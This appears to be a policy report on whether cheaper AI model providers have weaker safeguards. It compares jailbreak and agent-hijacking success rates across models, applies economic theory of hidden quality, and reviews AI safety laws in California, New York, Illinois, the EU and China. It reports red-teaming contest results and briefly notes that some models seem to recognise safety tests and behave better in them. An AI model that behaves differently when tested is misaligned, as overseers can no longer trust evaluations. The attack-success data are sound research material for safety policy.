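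Among Anthropic's models, the attacks succeeded more often against the cheaper ones, with success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Among Amazon's, the cheaper Nova 2 Lite did better than the older Nova 1 Premier. The gaps between companies were much wider. The attacks succeeded over six times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, an expensive model, as against Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest.

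Dziemian and colleagues also compared the attack success rate with each model's score on a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning more capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but this could easily be due to chance. Attacks worked 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on the questions. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that robustness did not rise uniformly with capability.

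Attacks that beat strong models also tended to work on weak ones. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. People who pay skilled attackers to break the best-protected models may therefore get attacks that work on most other models, whatever those models cost.

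These results are from late 2025, and Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The low rates are also per attempt, and a real attacker can try many times. In the benchmark Gray Swan built from the first contest, most models broke the rules in nearly all the simulated jobs after 10 to 100 attempts.

### Why the results cannot go into one table

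The attacks in these tests differ too much to combine the results into a larger sample. Attacks on xAI's cheap Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 7.3% of the time in the Huawei study of January 2026. In Cisco's conversations, attacks on the same model succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 43.5% with it on.

Cisco's attack conversations succeeded less than four times as often on Grok as on GPT-5.2. Comparing Cisco's 88.3% for Grok with Huawei's 0.2% for GPT-5.2 would instead make Grok, the cheaper model, look about 440 times easier to jailbreak. A table combining the two sources would therefore mostly show which tester used the stronger attack. If testers also tend to use one kind of attack on cheap open models and another on expensive closed ones, the combined data could show a correlation between price and safeguard strength where none exists.

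Fixed sets of attacks have a similar problem, because a model can score well on them and still fail against stronger attacks. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B, which costs $0.13 by the measure used above, scored 98.8 out of 100 on jailbreaks in *aiXamine* (2026), slightly above Claude 4.5 at 98.5 and well above Gemini 3 at 70.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro also beat Claude on a set of old jailbreaks, but it failed FAR.AI's test. Nobody has published a comparably strong attack on Qwen3.5-9B, so its score may not be good evidence of strong safeguards.

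### What changes along with price

Cheap models differ from expensive ones in many other ways that could affect safeguards. The most important is whether a company's filters were on during the test. The filter on DeepSeek's own service changed R1's safety by more than the gap between most cheap and expensive models. FAR.AI tested the flagships as customers get them, so filters could improve the results, while Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn their filters off. Cisco added no guardrails in its tests, but Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warn that some cloud providers' filters cannot be disabled, so even Cisco's results may reflect filters as well as the models themselves.

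Open-weight models tend to be much cheaper than closed ones. In the workplace study, the median price was $0.39 for open-weight models and $3.25 for closed models. Because downloaded models come without the developer's filters, a correlation between price and protection in actual use would partly reflect whether the models are open-weight.

A developer's country is a poor explanation for differences in safeguards. In the workplace study, the ten Chinese models ranged from 0.08% for MiniMax M2.7 to 46.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, while the American models ranged from zero to 27.6%. GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, although all three developers face the same rules.

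Company size does not predict safeguards well either, as the weak results of Meta's and ByteDance's models suggested. Google has far more money than Anthropic, but its flagship model was much easier to jailbreak in July.

A model's age matters more than its price. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B carried out 42.3% of the harmful workplace requests, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B carried out 2.5% and cost less than a quarter as much. The four older Qwen3 models are also much of the reason the two middle price groups did worse than the cheapest.

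The evidence on capability is mixed. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests agents connected to real software tools, found that models that were better at their tasks resisted attacks less well (a correlation of −0.57), whereas capable models had a slight advantage in Dziemian's contest. The evidence on model size is also unclear. The Huawei study found no consistent pattern. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but it covered only seven models and the result could be due to chance.

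Targeted work on safeguards seems to explain more than any of these factors. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker acknowledges that more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but argues that the large improvements come from "effort and investment, not model capability", and gives separate classifiers and additional training as examples. Cisco's researchers take a similar view of open-weight models. In Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, they say that a developer's priorities significantly influence resilience, with Google's Gemma 3 doing better than Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. Neither source explains why some companies invest more, but price pressure could be one reason.

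### Comparisons that hold something constant

Comparing models that share a developer, a country or a set of weights removes some of these other differences. In each pair below, both results come from the same test.

| What stays the same | Cheaper model | More expensive model | Better protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, same generation | GPT-5.4 mini: jailbroken in 12.2% of conversational attacks | GPT-5.4: 24.7% | Cheaper |
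| Google, same generation | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 2.3% harmful actions | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0% | More expensive |
| Anthropic, same generation | Haiku 5.5: hijacked within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases | Opus 5.5: 1.0% | More expensive |
| Alibaba, similar size | Qwen3.5-9B: 2.5% harmful actions | Qwen3-8B (older): 42.3% | Cheaper |
| US, open weights | gpt-oss-120b: 0.6% harmful actions | Llama 3.3 70B: 27.6% | Cheaper |
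| China, open weights | DeepSeek V4: more easily jailbroken by public prompts | GLM-5.2: refused most malicious hacking requests | More expensive |

These pairs are examples rather than a random sample, so the even split does not show how often cheap models have weaker safeguards. But if price had a strong general effect, counterexamples should be harder to find.

The best comparison would be between hosts that run the same weights at different prices, because the developer, country, age and capability would be identical. This has been done only in small part. Agarwal compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service and on Together, for example, but one pair of hosts cannot show whether cheaper hosts are less likely to run a filter. A tester could send the same harmful requests to all 17 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro and rank the hosts by price. With 17 hosts, a rank correlation with price would need to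 be stronger than about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

A setting can also affect safety more than the choice of model. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Reasoning uses more tokens, so a customer who turns it off to save money may unknowingly give up protection. Price can therefore affect safety even when no provider has weakened its safeguards.

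### Cheap and robust, expensive and weak

The clearest examples of cheap models with decent protection are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which cost $0.11 to $0.24 in the workplace study and carried out less than 1% of its requests. They also did better than DeepSeek's models in the US government's 2025 tests, though the smaller one did badly against attacks spread over several messages. Claude Haiku 5.5, which has strong biology filters, and GPT-5 mini, which carried out 0.05% of the workplace requests, are other examples. All of these come from companies that also sell expensive models, so none shows that a company that relies on low prices alone would pay for the same protection. MiniMax M2.7 is better evidence of that, with 0.08% harmful actions at $0.98, but the workplace study did not include jailbreak tests of it.

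Nova 2 Lite is a less convincing exception. It had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's conversations, but about 34% of Cisco's single prompts worked on it, so an attacker could use those instead.

Google's flagships are the clearest examples of expensive models with weak safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the late-2025 hijacking contest, Cisco's conversational attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 73% of the time, and FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used different attacks and model versions, so one unusual test is unlikely to explain the pattern. But when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

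Gemini 3.1 Pro costs much more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it fails in much the same way as that model and Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three refuse nearly every blunt request, but reusable jailbreaks work on them. Open release doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini is closed and Google could have blocked the attacks on its own servers.

The providers differ most in what happens after someone finds a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI run filters outside the model and can update them within days, and their flagships were the only ones that FAR.AI's jailbreaks did not beat. Google and xAI could do the same for their closed models but had left known techniques working. DeepSeek and Moonshot can improve their own services and their next releases, but they cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Low prices and weak safeguards are both common in that last group, but its members also release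 their models openly, which prevents such repairs whatever the model's price.

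## Why buyers cannot see safeguard quality, and what price competition does then

Buyers can learn little from price about how well a provider's safeguards work, so they need another way to judge them. Economists have studied hidden quality since 1970, and their work explains how competition can remove a feature that buyers would pay for. A safeguard can also disappear because its buyers never wanted it. Resistance to agent hijacking is at risk mainly because buyers can't see its quality, while refusal of misuse is at risk mainly because buyers don't want it.

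### What a buyer can find out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an experience good, whose quality they learn by drinking it. It credits Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) with the idea of credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs are a common example, because the owner often cannot tell whether a repair was necessary.

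An AI service combines all three kinds of quality.

| Feature | When the buyer learns about it | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Token price | Before buying | The buyer |
| Speed, and few refusals of harmless requests | While using the service | The buyer |
| Resistance to agent hijacking | Often never, without special tests | Mainly the buyer |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Partly from a few blunt questions, but jailbreaks need special tests | Mainly strangers |
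| Abuse monitoring | Almost never | Mainly strangers |

Hijacking is hard to notice because a successful attack can leave no trace in the agent's answer. Suppose an agent faces ten determined attacks a year and its owner discovers one in five of those that succeed. If 7.1% of attacks succeed, the rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts, the owner discovers one about every seven years. At the 1.0% rate against Opus 5.5, the owner discovers one every 50 years. Most customers will have changed models several times by then, so they cannot learn from experience which model is safer.

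### How hidden quality disappears

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In a dollar version of his example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides.

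Buyers can't see quality, so every car has the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the better cars leave the market and the average car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

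Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who already have a good or a bad car, AI providers choose the quality of their safeguards. Suppose protection against hijacking costs a provider $0.10 per million tokens and is worth $0.30 to buyers. Half of the providers offer it, but buyers cannot tell which, so they will pay any provider an extra $0.15. A provider that offers protection keeps $0.05, and one that doesn't keeps the full $0.15. Providers therefore drop the protection, and buyers eventually stop paying extra. Both sides lose, because the protection was worth $0.20 more than it cost.

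Buyers would still purchase the model without the safeguard, since they can see what the model does for them. The market therefore survives, and the loss of the safeguard does not show up in sales figures.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose among AI systems whose quality is hidden. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Learning from experience helped only a little.

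In one experiment, showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid the bad systems. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most systems were bad. This suggests that buyers can use a simple, incomplete score. However, the score measured accuracy, which is easier to understand than security. The researchers also fixed the quality of the systems, so the experiment does not show whether sellers would have improved them.

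In theory, sellers should reveal good quality voluntarily when buyers can easily check their claims. The best seller publishes its results, the next best follows to avoid looking worse, and buyers come to assume that any seller that publishes nothing has poor quality. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that this process often stops early because sellers publish favourable results and leave out or complicate the rest. AI companies can do the same by choosing which safety tests to report.

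### Protecting the buyer and protecting strangers

Buyers would want protection against hijacking if they could see it, so hidden quality is a good explanation for why that protection is weak. It is a poor explanation for weak protection against misuse, because a company that uses a model to write software gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help someone else with a weapon, and may face higher prices and wrongly blocked requests because of the safeguard. Misuse harms people outside the sale, which economists call an externality.

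Suppose that for every million tokens, a filter costs $0.05 and prevents an average of $0.50 in harm to strangers. Even if every buyer knows how well it works, most have a reason to choose the same service without the filter for $0.05 less. People who want to misuse the model prefer the unfiltered service even if it costs more.

Hidden quality and harm to strangers therefore need different remedies. Better information can fix hidden quality, because buyers will pay for protection once they can recognise it. Governments can address harm to strangers by requiring the safeguard from every provider or making providers pay for the damage. Information helps with that harm mainly by alerting regulators, journalists and the few customers who care about it, but it can also show misusers which service to choose.

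The two problems overlap somewhat. A hijacked agent can send scam messages to people who never bought the service. A bank would be embarrassed if its public chatbot explained how to commit fraud, so it wants the model to refuse some requests. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to refuse blunt requests whose answers would embarrass a customer if shared publicly, but much less reason to stop a patient criminal working through a private account.

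Price competition makes it harder for a host to keep a filter that only protects strangers, but it does not create the incentive to drop it, since a monopolist would save the same $0.05. A monopolist can keep the filter for ethical reasons or to avoid regulation without losing customers to a cheaper rival. A competing host that raises its price even slightly to pay for safeguards can lose nearly all the customers who always choose the cheapest option.

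### Reputation and thin margins

Sellers often provide good quality even when buyers can't see it before buying, because they want customers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that buyers tell each other about bad products immediately and never buy again from the firm that sold them. Even then, a firm will sell bad products if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it has no future profits to lose. Sellers keep quality high only if the price leaves them enough profit to make keeping customers worth more than cheating them.

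Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, added the time that buyers take to notice. Let m be the provider's profit per million tokens with the safeguard in place, s the saving from dropping it, r the interest rate per period, and T the number of periods before buyers notice. With steady sales, an honest provider's profits are worth this much today:

m × (1 + r) ÷ r

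A provider that drops the safeguard earns m + s for T periods and then nothing. Those profits are worth:

(m + s) × (1 + r) ÷ r × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T)

Keeping the safeguard pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

m ≥ s × ((1 + r)^T − 1)

The table shows the profit a provider needs, per million tokens, if the safeguard costs $0.10.

| Periods before buyers notice | r = 2% | r = 10% |
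|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.002 | $0.01 |
| 5 | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| 10 | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| 20 | $0.05 | $0.57 |

At 10%, a delay of ten periods raises the required profit from a tenth of the safeguard's cost to 1.6 times its cost. A rate of 10% a month is plausible, though very high for a bank loan, because r should also reflect customers who leave for unrelated reasons. A provider that pays 1% interest a month and loses 8% of its customers each month to newer models should use a rate of about 10%. Fast turnover in AI models therefore makes reputation a weaker incentive even when interest rates are low.

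The condition also shows how a price cut can weaken a safeguard. In the earlier example, a provider with a $0.05 monitor earned $0.83 at a price of $1.00 and $0.03 at a price of $0.20. Suppose the monitor protects customers against hijacking and r is 10%. The provider then has a reason to keep the monitor at the higher price if buyers would notice its absence within 30 periods, but at the lower price only if they would notice within four. If the running cost had fallen along with the price, profit might not have changed, and the incentive to drop the monitor would then have stayed the same.

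Buyers may also notice by chance rather than after a fixed delay. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of something that is hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have a probability d of noticing in each period, the required profit is r × s ÷ d. With s at $0.10 and r at 10%, that is $0.10 if d is 10% and $1.00 if d is 1%. A large provider is more likely to be exposed because more customers can discover a problem, but only if they tell others, and companies whose agents leak passwords may prefer not to.

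Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm has more to lose if it cannot recover its investment when it closes. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model and building a brand needs customers to return, while a host that rents servers by the month loses much less by closing. Their argument also assumes that a cheating firm cannot start again under a new name, but anonymous resellers of access to closed models may be able to do so easily. Reputation should therefore be a stronger incentive for large developers than for small hosts and resellers.

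A brand can also help protect the quality of a cheap product. Akerlof notes that companies often sell new products under an established brand name, which assures buyers of their quality. If customers who suffer a hijacking through Haiku also stop buying Opus, Anthropic loses much more than its profit on Haiku. This may explain why the best examples of cheap models with decent safeguards come from companies that also sell expensive ones.

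In Shapiro's model, a new seller builds a reputation by charging the price of the lowest-quality product until buyers have seen what it sells, then recovers the loss through higher prices. A low price can therefore be an investment in reputation or a sign of poor quality, and buyers cannot tell which from the price alone.

The condition does not apply to a safeguard that buyers do not want. If customers notice that a provider has stopped screening for weapons requests and keep buying anyway, the provider saves money indefinitely without losing sales. A high profit margin makes such a filter easier to afford but gives the provider no reason to keep it. That reason has to come from law, public pressure or the company's own values.

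A legal minimum standard can help with both problems. Shapiro shows that it reduces the profit needed to sustain good quality, because a cheating firm can no longer cut quality as far. If the law required $0.06 worth of a $0.10 safeguard, a firm could save only $0.04 by cheating. With r at 10% and T at 10, the profit needed would fall from $0.16 to $0.06. But people who would have preferred the cheapest, least protected product can no longer buy it.

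### Evidence from emissions tests and restaurants

Car emissions tests resemble misuse safeguards in that leniency pleases the customer and harms strangers. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

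Several findings suggest that garages were competing by cheating. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect of nearby rivals appeared in older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, so leniency helped garages keep customers. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, but this evidently did not remove the incentive to cheat.

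Because New York fixed the price, the study provides no direct evidence about price competition. Garages could not win customers with a discount, so they may have relied more on leniency than AI providers would. The comparison is also limited because every driver wants to pass, whereas few AI customers want help with a crime. The closest match is pressure to reduce refusals, since honest customers such as Hugging Face also want fewer of them.

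Carmakers compete on price, so they are a closer comparison in this respect. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on actual vehicle emissions that linked fierce competition to more cheating. Volkswagen's cars had devices that could detect laboratory tests and change how the cars ran. Several AI models also seem to recognise safety tests and behave better in them, although their developers may not have intended this.

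By contrast, a study of corporate misconduct found that competition deterred it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Misconduct was followed by significantly worse sales performance only when a company faced competition. These findings are compatible with the emissions studies if competition punishes misconduct that customers discover and dislike, and rewards misconduct that they want or never see. But this explanation is only a plausible guess, because the studies cover different industries.

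Restaurant hygiene is closer to protection against hijacking, because customers want it but cannot see it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B.

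Jin and Leslie's best-known result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, examined many more years of data and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, and illness also fell in nearby counties without grades. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply under the same title, but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California.

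Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue. The illness result mattered partly because it showed that kitchens had become cleaner. Without it, some of the rise in scores could be due to more generous grading. The remaining evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that customers respond to a simple grade than for the claim that the grade makes the product safer.

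*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later experiment with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found a similar response from customers. Posting hygiene scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. A grade for hijacking resistance might work in the same way. A grade for refusing misuse would be less likely to, since poor refusals do not harm most buyers.

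### Economic models of AI safety

Much of the recent theory about AI competition concerns races to build the most capable system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several models of these races. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues, the prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies keep racing when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder to slow down together. These models explain hurried launches better than a low-cost host's decision to run without a filter.

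Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes closer to the market for cheap models. One provider sells a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a customer unqualified legal advice. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for more safety training. Each business's cost per unit of output is:

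a + b ÷ n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the accident costs, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the accident costs.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, even though its rivals lose them.

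The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on better safety training, because it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit through its fees. For example, if the training costs $1 million and saves the businesses $1.5 million, but the provider can recover only half of that saving, it loses $250,000. Price competition between providers would probably reduce the share they can recover, although the main version of Tsoy's model has only one provider.

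These results apply to safeguards that protect the buyer. The businesses in the model know how safety training affects their costs, and they lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. If accidents harm only strangers and nobody traces them to the business, b is close to zero and the business has no reason to pay for safety. The provider also has difficulty charging for safety training if buyers cannot tell how much it has done.

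Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety level raises investment by both providers and businesses. But strict rules reduce their profits and could slow adoption or push the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could reduce safety. This did not happen in Tsoy's model, which treats competition and bargaining in more detail. The effect of a weak rule therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested against data from AI companies.

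### Reasons the damage may be smaller

Large business customers can test what they buy. Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 cost less than $50, so a bank choosing a model for thousands of employees can afford a more thorough one. When a provider serves the same model and filters to everyone, tests by a few careful customers also protect those who never test. Hijacking resistance is therefore much less hidden than calling it a credence good implies. But a bank is likely to test for attacks on itself and to keep the results private. It has little reason to check whether a stranger could get help with a weapon.

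Cloud companies that sell many developers' models can screen them for quality, much as Akerlof argued that restaurant chains reassure travellers who don't know the local options. These companies have a valuable reputation across many products. Cisco's researchers noted that some run filters that customers cannot switch off. These standards probably help most with business customers, since someone looking for the cheapest unfiltered tokens can use a small host or a marketplace.

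Legal liability could make providers take into account harm to people who aren't their customers. In an extension of Tsoy's model, making the provider liable for accidents gives results similar to the main version's. In practice, a victim has to find out which model the criminal used and prove that the model made a difference. Liability also deters a company only up to what it can lose. A host with $100,000 in assets has little more to fear from a $10 million claim than from a $100,000 one. Liability should therefore affect OpenAI or Google much more than the small hosts, where price competition is strongest.

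The falling cost of safeguards weakens the case against price competition more directly, because the profit needed to protect a reputation falls in proportion to s. If a filter becomes 95% cheaper, as Anthropic's did, the required profit in the ten-period example falls from $0.16 to less than $0.01. A small provider could then keep the filter even with a thin margin. This applies less easily to the staff who review accounts and search for new jailbreaks, because the cost of their work has not fallen in the same way and customers are even less likely to notice if a provider cuts it.

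Customers' dislike of over-refusal can lead a provider to remove a filter, as a lenient garage would, or to build one that makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic did the latter with Haiku 5.5. Honest customers notice when wrong refusals become less frequent, so competition rewards that improvement. They have much more trouble seeing whether the filter still stops a determined attacker, so a provider that loosens its filter can win the same customers at a lower cost.

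## Public tests, disclosure laws and their thresholds

Customers who cannot judge a filter themselves could learn about it from legally required disclosures or published government tests. Both exist in 2026, but the disclosure laws do not cover most low-cost providers, and governments have tested only a few of these providers' models.

### The state laws and the $500 million line

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions of frontier AI developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education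 (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
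| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Large developers only |

Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, but the report has to give only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Only large developers have to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was about a fifth of the threshold for a large developer, so even if GLM-5.2 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, these laws would not require Z.ai to publish anything about how well the model resists misuse.

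A revenue threshold also lets cheap providers sell more tokens before it applies, although opportunities for misuse depend more on how much people use a model than on what they pay for it. In AISI's simulated attacks, 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, Anthropic would reach $500 million in annual revenue after selling about 590 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek after about 42 quadrillion, 71 times as many.

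California's legislators deliberately left out smaller companies to avoid burdening firms behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those firms' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The law directs the department to focus on "well-resourced" developers at the frontier, so the review seems unlikely to extend the law to a company like Z.ai. In an undated analysis, the United States Studies Centre counted only three models above the thresholds.

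The laws also cover only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Most of the faster, cheaper attacks that the NCSC described in November would fall outside this definition.

The definition is strict about which dangerous information a developer can disregard. The information must be available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's open model that gives the same answers. The clause about rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on roughly that excuse.

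None of the three laws sets a minimum level of protection, but they make it harder for a large developer to drop a safeguard quietly. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time a company breaks its own framework and up to $3 million each time after that. An earlier version of the law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

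These fines are small compared with what a high-traffic provider could save by dropping a monitor. At the OpenRouter traffic of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, dropping one that costs a hypothetical $0.05 per million tokens would save about $1.7 million a week.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Under the engrossed text of SB 315, which predates the final law, the auditor can have no financial stake in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework but does not have to attack the model, so a company with a vague framework could pass even if its model is easy to jailbreak.

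### Hosts and distilled models

None of the three state laws covers a company that only hosts someone else's model, because each defines a developer as a company that trains a model. Fine-tuning a downloaded model doesn't bring a company under the California or New York law unless the company itself used enough computing power to pass the threshold.

Distilled models fall far below the threshold, which does not count the computing that went into the teacher model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. DeepSeek distilled its 70-billion-parameter student on about 800,000 examples. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, the training took about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about one sixty-thousandth of the threshold.

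New York's 2025 bill included some distilled models in its definition of a frontier model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model qualified if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing. The amended law has no such clause. The original bill would have missed most distillers anyway, because it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that only distilled models would have had to make about twenty at $5 million each before the bill covered it.

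Large cloud companies could fill some of the gap by testing the models they host. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security essay by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, found that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider that had publicly reported testing a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, and leaves that work to customers.

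Developers have some power over hosts through their licences. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to Kimi K3 and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot could use these agreements to make hosts run a filter, though the terms may never become public. DeepSeek gave up this option by releasing V4 Pro under the MIT licence.

### Lower thresholds in Europe

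The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and it applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, including as downloads. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²³ operations, must document them and summarise the training data. These basic duties do not require safeguards against misuse.

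The EU's law sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers have to test these models against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, so the EU's law is the only one of the four that could cover a highly capable distilled model.

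The EU rules still don't cover most hosts and distillers. A company that modifies another's model counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², twenty times the estimated computation for DeepSeek's student model. Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025, such as R1, also have until August 2027 to comply.

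The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or ask it to withdraw a model, but prefers to talk to the provider first.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports more than 30 recipients. The Commission did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

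Some of the recipients were probably companies that had not signed the EU's code of practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, so at least nine requests must have gone to non-signatories unless the list has grown. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer has signed. Low-cost developers may therefore have received requests, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did, and the answers are not public.

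### Testing in China

China requires companies to register many public chatbots with the authorities. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan as saying that China does not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models. The system depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

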